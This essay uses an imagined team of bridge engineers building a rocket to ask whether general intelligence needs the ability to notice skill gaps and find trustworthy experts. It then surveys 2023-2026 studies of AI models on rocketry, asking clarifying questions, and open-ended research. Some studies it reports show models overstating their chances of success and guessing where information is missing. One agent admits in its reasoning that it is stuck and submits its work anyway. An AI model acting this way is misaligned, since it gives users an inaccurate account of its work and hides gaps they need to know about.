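People who do get advice often make too little use of it. In experiments that Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger reported in 2000, people made an estimate, saw someone else's, and could then revise their own. They gave their own opinion more weight than the adviser's. They also formed views of their advisers quickly, and advisers lost a good reputation more easily than they gained one. Favouring your own estimate makes some sense, because you know your reasons for it and may not know the adviser's. But this doesn't justify a bridge engineer in favouring an opinion about combustion that she has no reasons for. She may also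 stop listening to a good propulsion engineer who makes one early mistake.

Other evidence favors the engineers. Ballantyne and Dunning (2018), in *Trespassing Onto Other Experts’ Turf*, report that people who lacked basic knowledge of the scientific method were overwhelmingly dismissive of scientists, while those who understood it well trusted scientists more and were more willing to defer to them. Most engineers belong to the second group. They have also spent their careers relying on soil surveys and steel certificates that other people produced.

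A team can hire an expert without deciding to ask anything. In *Rocket Science 5*, Steve Blank describes how this happened in the 1990s at his video game company, Rocket Science. The company planned to bring Hollywood stories and characters to players who mostly wanted to shoot things, and it spent heavily on video technology, art directors and script editors. Nobody on the executive team had worked at a games company, and nobody on the board had experience with games. When Blank raised this with the partner who ran the studio, the partner said he had been playing games since he was ten and knew what was great.

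Blank was still uneasy, so he hired a vice-president of marketing from Sega, which made one of the consoles the games would run on. Two weeks later, the vice-president asked whether Blank had seen anyone play the games. Blank had seen video clips and storyboards, and sent him to collect orders. A month later, the vice-president reported that distributors and customers had seen a few finished pieces and thought the games stank. Blank replied that this couldn't be true, because the company was on the cover of *Wired*, and told him to stop annoying the designers.

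Blank noticed the gap and found a real expert, but he had hired the man to sell the games and would not listen to his opinion of them. Blank concludes that lacking expertise in a field "is not always fatal", but believing that you don't need any is. One company's story can't establish that, and Blank tells it with hindsight. A man who had left Sega to join the company commented that Blank takes too much of the blame. He wrote that the whole industry was excited about cinematic games and that the Sega CD flopped, so even a good game might have sold badly. He also recalled that everyone in a focus group hated one of the games, which is harder to explain by the failure of the hardware.

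Whether capable people ask for help therefore depends a good deal on their circumstances. Admiring journalists and investors were telling Blank that he was right. A team that has just watched its engine explode gets no such reassurance, and will probably find it easier to ask.

### Picking a real expert

Suppose the team tries to hire an expert, and two propulsion engineers apply. Ruth wants an engine with pumps, which force the propellants into the combustion chamber. Carl wants to push the propellants in by pressurising the tanks instead, because he says pumps are the hardest part of any engine to get right. Each says the other's design will fail. The bridge engineers have to choose, but choosing easily would take the knowledge of engines that they are trying to hire.

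This is the novice-expert problem. Socrates raises it in one of Plato's dialogues when he asks whether a man can tell a real doctor from a pretender. The standard modern treatment is Goldman's *Experts* (2001), which focuses on a novice who faces two rival experts and has no time to become an expert himself. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that the novice could use.

The team can start with the candidates' *arguments*. Goldman distinguishes claims that a novice can check from those that only experts can. The bridge engineers can check more claims than most novices could. Carl's tanks have to hold a much higher pressure than Ruth's, so their walls have to be thicker, and the team can work out how much weight that adds. But it can't check Ruth's assurance that her engine will burn smoothly.

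Even if the team can't follow the argument between Ruth and Carl, it can notice who answers the other's objections. Goldman thinks that if Ruth answers each of Carl's objections and he never answers hers, the team may reasonably take that as a sign that she knows more. Goldman warns that quick and fluent answers are a poor guide, because people can practise them. A careful engineer may also say "I'd have to test that" more often than a bluffer does.

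The second kind of evidence is *agreement from other experts*. If five propulsion engineers side with Ruth, that seems to count for more than one, but Goldman proves that it need not. Suppose the team starts out thinking that Ruth's design has an even chance of working. It consults an engineer who would approve 80% of good designs and 20% of bad ones. His approval is four times as likely if the design is good as if it is bad, which raises the team's estimate to 4/5, or 80%. What a second approval adds depends on how the second engineer reached it:

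| Evidence for Ruth's design | How much likelier if the design is good | Probability that it is good |
|---|---|---|
| One engineer approves | 4 times | 80% |
| A second approves because he always copies the first | 4 times | 80% |
| A second approves after a partial check of his own | 6 times | 86% |
| A second, equally good, approves independently | 16 times | 94% |

The partial checker in the third row agrees with the first engineer 90% of the time when the first is right and 60% when he is wrong, so his approval multiplies the odds that the first is right by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. A second person's agreement adds evidence only if he is more likely to agree with a true opinion than with a false one. A hundred followers who would agree with a guru whether or not he was right add no evidence for what he said. Rocketry is a small field, and many people in it trained under the same few engineers,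 so the team should ask each referee where he learned the trade and whether he has looked at the calculations himself.

*Credentials and the appraisals of third parties* come next. A degree or a job history shows that some institution was once satisfied with the candidate, but how much this proves depends on the institution. Goldman mentions a critique of the mental health professions that found plenty of credentials but doubtful expertise. Credentials are more reliable in propulsion, because an engine company's products either work or don't. Still, "six years on a flight-proven engine" could describe the person who designed the injector or the person who ordered the gaskets, but a former supervisor would know which.

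The team can also consider each candidate's *interests and biases*. Goldman cites a comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. If the team finds that Carl owns a share in a firm that makes high-pressure tanks, it has learned something important without knowing any propulsion. But Ruth also has an interest, because she wants the job and her design would employ her for longer. Comparing interests helps the team choose only when one candidate's are clearly worse. It doesn't help against a bias that everyone in a field shares, which outsiders seldom detect.

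Goldman thinks the last kind, *track records*, may be the best evidence a novice can get. A claim that only experts can judge today may become one that anybody can judge later, so a novice can sometimes tell which of an expert's past answers were right. Few people can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but on that day everyone in the street will know. Similarly, you don't need to understand a car to see that it runs again after a mechanic has worked on it. One of Goldman's own examples is the Moon landing, which could hardly have succeeded by guesswork because there were so many wrong ways to attempt it.

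Launch results are public, but they are of limited use in hiring because they belong to companies rather than individual engineers, and an engineer may work on only a few new rockets in a career. They can also mislead the team about people who are still learning. By August 2008, all three of SpaceX's launches had failed, so a team that judged SpaceX's engineers by that record would have turned them away a month before they reached orbit.

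Goldman concludes that novices can sometimes pick out experts on good grounds, but that their position is often daunting. The bridge engineers are probably better placed than many novices. They can check part of the argument, they know how engineering firms work, and the best evidence in this field comes from engine tests and launches, whose results are easy to observe.

### What money can't buy

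In the open version, the team has a hiring budget. John Wentworth, who writes on the forum LessWrong, has argued that money does little for people who can't recognise expertise. One of his examples is Louis XV of France, who died of smallpox in 1774. Some country people already believed that milkmaids who had caught cowpox were safe from smallpox. The king could have paid any price for that knowledge, but he had no way to tell it from the other remedies on offer.

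Wentworth's follow-up, *When Money Is Abundant, Knowledge Is The Real Wealth*, extends the argument to the present. Some people probably know which orders from a president would raise economic output, he writes, but the president can't tell those people from the millions who wrongly think they know. Jeff Bezos can't buy a cure for cancer, although there is probably some way to spend a billion dollars that would produce one in five years.

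Both examples depend heavily on the word "probably". If nobody knows how to cure cancer, Bezos fails because there is no expert to find, not because he can't recognise one. Rockets are a different case, since hundreds of people have demonstrably put things into orbit, and Bezos's own company, Blue Origin, has now done so too. Wentworth's argument is strongest where success is invisible or comes too late to guide the choice of expert. It applies less to rocket engines than to, say, an organisation's security, since a firm that no one has attacked looks the same as a firm that no one could break into.

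### Learning the job before delegating it

In *Do not hand off what you cannot pick up*, Oliver Habryka describes a rule for his staff at Lightcone that they may not delegate a task they don't know how to perform themselves, unless they have to or the task is highly specialised. He writes that someone who can't judge the work will probably choose an incompetent person to do it, and that a competent one may notice that nobody is checking and get lazy. An outsider who controls a crucial task may also see an advantage in being indispensable and try to stop anyone else from learning the task.

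The rule doesn't require anyone to become as skilled as the specialist. When a toilet at Lightcone's campus leaks, a staff member is supposed to call a plumber, ask what he would do, and then make the repair while he watches. Next time, they can hire a plumber and will know how long the repair should take. Habryka estimates he spent about 20 hours learning the basics of kitchen renovation from his contractor, and says it made him much better at finding good contractors.

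One commenter claims that to hire reliably from the top tenth of a trade, you or someone you trust must be better than three-quarters of its practitioners, but that being better than a quarter is enough to avoid complete charlatans. The commenter offers no data, and the exact figures are surely invented, but it is plausible that spotting a fraud takes much less skill than choosing between two good engineers.

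Other commenters object that performing a task and judging it are different abilities. Good salespeople often make bad sales managers, and people who have never cooked can tell when a meal is awful. One commenter adds that you can rewire a kitchen badly and not find out until the house burns down. Habryka agrees about the danger and doesn't encourage people to run their own electrical lines, but he thinks they can easily learn what the steps are.

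Propulsion falls under the exception for highly specialised tasks, and it is at least as dangerous as wiring. The bridge engineers could still follow the spirit of the rule, which is to try a job before hiring someone to do it. Before hiring anyone to design the real engine, they could pay an experienced engineer to help them build and fire a small one. They would learn what a good injector looks like and which questions expose a bluffer. If they need to do this to hire well, then even a team with access to specialists has to study a little of everything before deciding whose help to buy.

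### Letting the engine decide

A defender of the usual reply can object that this makes hiring sound harder than it is. The team only has to judge Ruth's engine, not Ruth herself, and it can do that by bolting the engine to a test stand, lighting it, and measuring how hard it pushes and for how long. Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it, as with a sudoku.

This is a good reply, and it answers most of the worry about charlatans. A fraud may survive an interview, but his engine won't run. How fine a judgement the team can make depends on how often it can afford to test. Suppose an engine passes ten test firings in a row:

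| True chance of working each time | Chance of ten successes in a row |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 |
| 0.8 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 |
| 0.97 | 0.74 |

Ten successful tests almost rule out an engine that works half the time, but an engine that fails one time in ten would still pass all ten about a third of the time. An experienced propulsion engineer might see the flaw in the drawings, but the team lacks that expertise.

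The team also can't test-fire an engine until it has hired people to build it. If the engine takes two years to build and then fails, the team has lost two years, and it may not know whether to blame Ruth, the welder or its own specifications. The team can shorten the wait by asking for a small part first, such as a single injector. A ground test stand can't test everything, though. Guidance engineers can run their software in simulation, but only against problems that somebody thought to include.

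### Using the advice in the whole design

A team needs more than three good specialists to build a rocket. The new companies in the FAA's records employed professional rocket engineers, but most of these companies lost their first rocket. Part of the reason may be that a decision in one subsystem changes what the others have to do. If the team accepts Carl's engine, the tanks get heavier. The structures group then has to save weight elsewhere, the engine has to lift more, and the guidance engineers have to steer a different rocket from the one they planned for.

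Steven Byrnes thinks work like this needs one person who knows several fields. In a former job, he would sketch a system's algorithms, calculate how much of the signal would get through, read the specifications of lasers and programmable chips, and work out what the users needed. He wasn't the best at any of these tasks and wasn't very good at some. But a specialist who knew only lasers would keep trying to improve the laser even when the best solution was a different algorithm. A problem with the chip sometimes went away once somebody realised that the users didn't need what they had asked for.

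SpaceX found this kind of solution after a collision between stages ended its third flight. It had the next rocket wait a few seconds longer before separating, which cost almost nothing and worked. A propulsion specialist might instead have tried to make the engine shut down more sharply.

One person probably doesn't need to hold all the knowledge. Nobody understands every part of a large rocket, and aerospace companies manage with systems engineers, written agreements about how the parts fit together, and meetings. But they do need somebody who knows enough about two neighbouring subsystems to see that a change in one will disrupt the other. The bridge engineers could hire a systems engineer for this, but they would have to choose her well too, and she would have more influence over the rocket than any other specialist they hired.

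Engineers who have never built a rocket may also be better suited to the work than they seem. An engineer who has built bridges has had to reconcile what the architect wants with what the ground can support and what the client will pay. Her habit of asking what else a change affects will be useful on a rocket too, although she will need months with the specialists before she knows the answers.

### What the four steps do to the odds

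In the earlier example with ten subsystems, the team's seven good ones each work with probability 0.97 and its three weak ones each work with probability 0.5. A real expert would raise a weak subsystem's probability to 0.97, while a false expert would leave it at 0.5. If the team has a 0.9 chance of getting a real expert for a weak subsystem, that subsystem works with probability 0.9 × 0.97 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.923. If the chance is 0.5, the subsystem works with probability 0.735.

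| What the team does about its three weak areas | Calculation | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|
| Hires nobody | 0.97⁷ × 0.5³ | 0.10 |
| Gets a real expert in each with probability 0.5 | 0.97⁷ × 0.735³ | 0.32 |
| Gets one with probability 0.9 in two areas, and never notices the third | 0.97⁷ × 0.923² × 0.5 | 0.34 |
| Gets a real expert in each with probability 0.9 | 0.97⁷ × 0.923³ | 0.64 |
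| Certainly gets a real expert in each | 0.97¹⁰ | 0.74 |

Hiring triples the team's chance of success even if its judgment of each candidate is no better than a coin toss. Overlooking one of the three gaps lowers that chance about as much as judging candidates poorly in all three. Even perfect choices in the other two areas would then bring the team's chance of success only to 0.38.

Test firings can help the team correct a bad choice of expert. Suppose the coin-tossing team can detect a false expert by his results and replace him, up to twice in each area. It then ends up with a real expert in any given area with probability 1 − 0.5³, or 0.875, and the rocket's chance of success rises from 0.32 to 0.61, almost as high as if the team had been a good judge from the start. However, the failed tests take time and wreck hardware.

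The table assumes that a real expert's advice always gets into the design. If the team instead has a 90% chance of completing each of the four steps in each weak area, it completes all four in a given area only about 66% of the time, and the rocket has a 43% chance of success. A team that is good but not excellent at each step would therefore still lose more than half its rockets.

These figures all treat the three areas as independent, which is doubtful. A team that picks a smooth talker over a real expert in one area may well do so in all three. If the coin-tossing team picked either well in every area or badly in every area, its chance would be 0.42 instead of 0.32, because its good picks would always occur together. The inputs are still invented, but the figures do show that a competent team can get the expertise for most of the gaps in its knowledge and still have a rocket that will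 probably fail.

### Whether generality requires these abilities

The usual reply depends on the premise that these four abilities are part of general intelligence.

There is a good case for the premise. Unlike most skills, these four are useful in nearly every field, because nobody in any field knows enough alone. Byrnes already requires a general system to find or build specialists when it needs them, which it can't do without noticing the need. Levy and Varley reach a similar requirement in *Mind the guardrails*. They argue that judging outside one's own field is legitimate more often than most philosophers have recognised, but only for someone who also has a refined sense of how and to whom to defer.

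The first argument against is that knowing who the experts are is itself a kind of expertise. Goldman calls it "meta-expertise", and *Experts: What Are They and How Can Laypeople Identify Them?* remarks that, strictly speaking, this is just another very specific domain. Someone can be good at judging surgeons but bad at choosing a builder. Habryka classes hiring with management, which he thinks takes a good engineer a year or more to learn. If that is right, engineers who hire badly, like engineers who can't design a combustion chamber, lack a skill they could learn, and the rocket argument applies to hiring too. Some people also learn very well from books and experiments but are bad at dealing with other people. It would be odd to say that a mathematician lacks general intelligence because she once trusted the wrong accountant.

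Both answers treat the four abilities together, but they have little in common. Noticing that you don't understand something is very close to learning, since someone who never notices has no reason to study. It also needs no colleagues or money. Picking a propulsion engineer depends heavily on local knowledge, such as which companies are good and what a liar in that trade sounds like. Deciding to ask depends partly on temperament, and Blank's trouble looks more like vanity than stupidity. Using the advice depends both on facts about rockets and on the ability to see how a change in one place affects another, which people use in every kind of planning.

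A team's failure is stronger evidence about its general intelligence at some steps than at others. Engineers who hire a plausible fraud as their first propulsion engineer have made a mistake that intelligent people often make. If they find him out when the engine fails and choose more carefully the second time, they are doing what a general learner should. It would be much stronger evidence against their general intelligence if three engines in a row exploded and nobody on the team suspected that they lacked some knowledge about engines.

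## Whether AI systems notice and fill gaps in their skill

Byrnes, Chollet, and Hendrycks and colleagues all defined generality with machines in mind, so we can fairly judge AI systems the way we judged the engineers. A system that lacks a skill can learn it, use a tool instead, or ask somebody. But it will rarely do any of these unless something shows it that the skill is missing.

### Rockets in text and in simulation

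In early 2023, Brumfiel (2023), in *We asked the new AI to do some simple rocket science*, put elementary questions about rocketry to ChatGPT and had specialists check the answers. One answer concerned the rocket equation, which gives the speed a rocket can gain:

Δv = vₑ × ln(m₀ / m₁)

Here Δv is the gain in speed, vₑ is the speed of the exhaust, m₀ is the rocket's mass with its propellant, and m₁ is its mass without it. A rocket that is nine-tenths propellant by mass has a mass ratio (m₀/m₁) of 10, so it can gain 2.3 times its exhaust speed. Tiera Fletcher, a rocket scientist, found that ChatGPT's version of the equation was missing too many variables to work. Image generators drew impressive-looking engines with no opening for the hot gas to escape. ChatGPT's text sounded authoritative even where the equation was wrong, whereas a bridge engineer who had forgotten the equation would have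 known to look it up.

Two years later, language models could produce reasonable designs for small rockets. In *LLMs for Engineering*, Simonds (2025) connected several of them to RocketPy, a simulator that had predicted the peak altitude of real flights to within 2%. Each model chose a commercial motor from a list and set the rocket's size, materials, fins and parachutes. RocketPy simulated the flight and returned the results, and the model could try again.

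In one task, the rocket had to climb to 3,048 metres (10,000 feet). In the other, it had to land at a point about 5.7 kilometres away. Accuracy counted for half the marks in the first task and three-quarters in the second, and the rest depended on factors such as cost, strength and a gentle landing. For comparison, Simonds gave one person who had competed in university rocketry for several years ten attempts at each task.

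| Designer | Altitude, before feedback | Altitude, best | Landing, before feedback | Landing, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced amateur | 44 | 77 | 46 | 92 |
| Claude 3.7 | 62 | 76 | 29 | about 69 |
| o1 | 61 | about 69 | 31 | 72 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, before and after training | 19 | 80 | 2 | 96 |

The figures for Claude and o1 before feedback are averages over ten designs, and Qwen's are averages over its first batch. Both larger models started well ahead of the amateur on altitude, but the amateur passed them within five attempts. Claude still finished just below the amateur after 30 attempts. Neither model came close to the amateur on landing, which depends on the wind and on when the parachutes open.

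Simonds then trained Qwen, a much smaller model, by reinforcement learning, which made it more likely to produce the kinds of design that scored well. Qwen beat the amateur at both tasks and landed one rocket within 12 metres of the target. This took about 3,000 simulated flights, compared with the amateur's ten, though a fair comparison would also count the amateur's years of competitions and the text Qwen was trained on. Qwen learned a new skill, but Simonds decided that it needed practice and arranged it. Deep Blue would similarly have relied on people to notice that it needed to learn a changed version of chess.

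The simulator left out most of what makes rockets hard for newcomers. The motors came ready-made, so nobody had to design an engine, and welds couldn't crack. The instructions included the scoring code, which no real team gets. Simonds acknowledges that RocketPy can't represent every difficulty of manufacturing or weather, and that one person's ten attempts don't show the best that people can do. Building a rocket also takes practical skill, and in the biology trial, language models gave novices little measurable help with practical work.

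Later projects have given models more tools. *RocketSmith* (2026) responds to Simonds's finding by leaving stability, trajectory and mass calculations to specialised software instead of the model. *RocketAgent* (2026) presents an agent for designing the thrust chambers of liquid-fuelled engines, which is closer to the part that the bridge engineers couldn't do. But when developers choose a tool in advance, they, rather than the model, have noticed the gap it fills.

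AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in several steps, still have difficulty with professional engineering software. *EngiWorld* (2026) contains 1,301 tasks in 26 such programs. In September 2026, the best model scored 44.7 out of 100, and agents rarely completed tasks that required coordinating several programs. A team of rocket specialists also has trouble coordinating when a change to the engine alters the tanks.

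### Predicting failure

A system that could predict its own failures could look for help when it needed it. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models whether they would succeed at tasks, and every model was overconfident. Most could still distinguish likely successes from likely failures better than chance, which is a separate ability from estimating the chance of success accurately. A model that predicts a 90% chance of success on tasks it always completes and 60% on tasks it never completes distinguishes the two groups perfectly, but greatly overestimates its chances on the second.

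On long tasks, several leading models became more overconfident as they went along. When the models were shown examples of their own failures, some lowered their estimates of how likely they were to succeed and made much better decisions, while others didn't. Their choices mostly made sense given their estimates, so Barkan and colleagues attribute the bad decisions to the estimates.

*Blind Spots* (2026) reports that models still overestimated their success rates on computer tasks when they made predictions before taking any action. GLM-5.2 overestimated its rate by 13 percentage points on one set of tasks and 15 on a harder set. The much smaller Qwen3.5-9B overestimated its rate by 38 and 41 points.

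Language models may guess partly because guessing scores better than giving no answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares models to students in an exam. Suppose a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer or a blank earns nothing. A student with a 20% chance of being right expects 0.2 points from guessing and none from leaving a blank, so she should always guess. If a wrong answer lost her a point, guessing would earn her 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 points on average, and she should leave a blank.

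Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests of language models reward guessing, and that developers optimise their models to do well on those tests. They want the leading benchmarks to be scored differently, because one more test for made-up answers would do little while the main ones still reward guessing. This explains why a model might guess instead of reporting that it lacks the information. But a model may also be unable to detect that gap, and a different scoring rule wouldn't by itself supply the missing information.

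### Asking for what is missing

Most tests of coding agents also reward guessing, since they supply all the necessary information and mark only the result. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 300 software and database tasks, each with three to five essential details removed or made unclear. For example, a request to count "quick pit stops" in a racing database didn't define "quick". The agent could ask a simulated colleague, who supplied a detail only when asked about it. The table shows the share of tasks each model solved at least once in three tries, as of April 2026.

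| Model | Database tasks, all details given | Database tasks, had to ask | Software tasks, all details given | Software tasks, had to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |

These drops look so large partly because one missed detail ruins a task, as one weak subsystem ruins a rocket. On database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 obtained about 61% of the missing details. If it found each of four details independently with that probability, it would find all four 14% of the time, and would do so at least once in three tries 36% of the time. The 36% figure is close to its actual score.

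The models failed at different steps. The GPT models seldom noticed that anything was missing. Claude often did, but in 45% of one class of failures it acknowledged in its written reasoning that it was stuck and submitted its work anyway. A team of engineers that noticed a gap in its skill and didn't ask for help would have the same problem.

Claude also needed to start work before it could notice most of the gaps. When it had the task description but could not explore the database, the share of missing details it obtained fell from 61% to 11%. We shouldn't expect engineers to be able to list everything they don't know about rockets before they start work either.

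Scores improved slowly over the next few months. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 led Scale AI's *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* leaderboard with 27.7% on both kinds of task combined, ahead of Opus 4.6 with 24.3%. The margins of error were about five points, so the difference could be due to chance.

Explicit instructions can help much more. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial coding agents in May 2026, first as sold and then with detailed guidance on when and how to ask questions. The second setup also gave them another way to ask and, in some versions, a warning that they would fail if they didn't ask. The success rate of OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, rose from 7% to 53%, while that of Anthropic's Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, rose only from 3% to 15%. GPT-5.5 could evidently ask useful questions but seldom did so unprompted. With the instructions,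 it had less to notice on its own, like bridge engineers whose manager tells them every morning that they don't know enough about rockets.

Training can make models ask questions more habitually. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues rewarded a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, for relevant questions and penalised it for irrelevant ones. It then asked better questions and solved more tasks it hadn't seen. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on software tasks, and vice versa, which suggests that it had learned something more general than what to ask about databases.

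*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks to see whether they would stop when necessary. One task in each pair was sound, and the other contained a single problem that should have made the agent refuse or ask. In July 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro handled both versions correctly in 59.5% of pairs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 59.4%. Models that were better at completing tasks were not reliably better at stopping when they should.

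On average, the models got 61% of pairs right when a tool was missing or broken, but only 40% when information was missing, ambiguous or in conflict. An agent can read its list of tools and see that one isn't there, but nobody can give it a list of the facts it hasn't been told. Similarly, bridge engineers can more easily notice that their workshop has no test stand than that they have never heard of sloshing fuel.

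### Asking the question that matters

Asking a lot of questions doesn't help much if they are the wrong ones. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, tested this with 43 planning tasks, such as routing vans or assigning nurses. A simulated member of staff knew facts that were missing from the records. Some of these facts changed the best plan, such as that one van had to be back by 10:00, while others sounded just as important but changed nothing. These were the results in November 2026:

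| Model | Questions per task | First plan unworkable | Last plan unworkable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 44% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 44% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 58% |

When the models had all the facts from the start, only 5% to 28% of their first plans were unworkable, so most could have planned well if they had known what to plan for. The three models that regularly asked questions learned 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of those that didn't, so their questions only weakly favored the facts that mattered. On one set of larger tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked roughly 11 questions per task but learned only 37% of the facts that mattered.

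The last column shows the plans after up to two rejections. GLM-5.3 Flash asked almost no questions but improved greatly once it was told that its first plan was wrong. That ability is useful when a failed plan does no harm, but relying on it to build a rocket would be expensive.

The task was harder than it would be in an office because the simulated member of staff answered only questions about specific things, so "any other constraints?" got no useful answer. Tang and colleagues wanted to stop agents from collecting every fact with one question, but a sensible newcomer would ask that question. A team that invited a retired rocket engineer to look for gaps in its plans would be asking it too. The human participants answered questions rather than asking them, so the study doesn't show how many unworkable plans people would have made under the same rule.

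### Six days of research

The clearest case of a system getting good advice and failing to use it comes from AI research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the main question of each of two unpublished papers to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. One paper was about the personalities that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when data no longer resemble what a model was trained on. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for running the model, and more for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the results as if reviewing them for a leading conference.

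The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired faulty computing set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments. The researchers thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable, but gave their two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They criticised the choice of data and experiments, and objected that one agent had tried a few signals without success and concluded that no working signal existed.

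The agents did fairly well at the first of the four steps of seeking expertise. They identified their papers as not good enough because a separate AI reviewer rejected every draft, although it usually rated the drafts as near misses while the human experts thought they were far worse. We learn little about the second step because Kirgis and colleagues had instructed the agents to get reviews.

At the third step, choosing which sources to trust, both agents gave too much weight to the most lenient of the outside AI reviewing tools. One agent never used the strongest tool, although it had a paid credit for it.

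The agents did worst at the fourth step. The AI reviewers had raised many of the same objections as the human experts, but had mixed them with minor ones, and the agents treated them all as about equally serious. They answered criticism of their basic approach by adding qualifications and claiming less. Neither agent started again, though both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five.

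GPT-5.6 Sol had similar trouble when it worked on the second question. It used real data, where Opus 4.8 had relied mostly on artificial changes. But it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, and had little left to test the one it chose.

Two questions are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help, which could have affected how they designed the study or interpreted the results. The agents also had to submit a paper, so they couldn't admit failure, and a weak negative result may have been the closest they could come to doing so.

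We also don't know how people from outside the field would have done. Bridge engineers given six days to produce a leading paper on language models would almost certainly fail, and nobody would conclude that they lacked general intelligence. For the same reason, the rejections alone are weak evidence that the agents lack it. The stronger evidence is that the agents kept polishing the same paper even though they had money, time and a list of their main faults.

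### What the results imply under each view

Neither these systems nor the people who set the tests are good at everything, so none of them has general intelligence if that requires hyperproficiency.

If generality is measured by proficiency across many fields, asking for missing information is one more ability to test. Chen and colleagues could accept every score above and still hold that language models are generally intelligent, since plenty of intelligent people guess when they should ask. A model could also get a high total, such as a high AGI score from Hendrycks and colleagues, while being bad at asking. But being bad at asking is more like amnesia than deafness, because it makes other gaps harder to fill. That is a reason to report this ability separately, as Hendrycks and colleagues recommend for their ten abilities.

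The results look worse for AI systems if generality is the ability to acquire skills, at least on Byrnes's version, which requires a system to find or build what it lacks. In most of these studies, people did that for the system. Simonds arranged the training, the developers chose *RocketSmith*'s tools, and a long set of instructions got Codex to ask. If we count those people as part of the system, it fills its gaps rather well, but then we are no longer judging the model alone. On Chollet's measure, Qwen's 3,000 flights would count heavily against it, while the amateur's five attempts would count as efficient.

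AI systems may still be able to acquire this ability, despite these scores. Qwen3 32B learned to ask better questions after training on 120 tasks, and some of what it learned carried over to a different kind of work. A defender of the skill-acquisition view could therefore say that current models are general in a limited way and becoming more so. For that to be more than another promise of future improvement, the defender would have to name a test in advance, such as one in a new field where the agent gets no reminder to ask questions and has to obtain most of the missing facts within a fixed number of them.

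People who think all intelligence is specialised can cite Qwen as evidence that specialists perform better, since a small model that had practised one job beat much larger models that hadn't. But the result doesn't show that broad training is wasted. Simonds thinks Qwen needed so few flights because its general training had already taught it some physics and engineering, so it didn't have to begin with random designs. He didn't train a larger model in the same way, so his results don't show whether a broader model would have learned to land a rocket in fewer flights.
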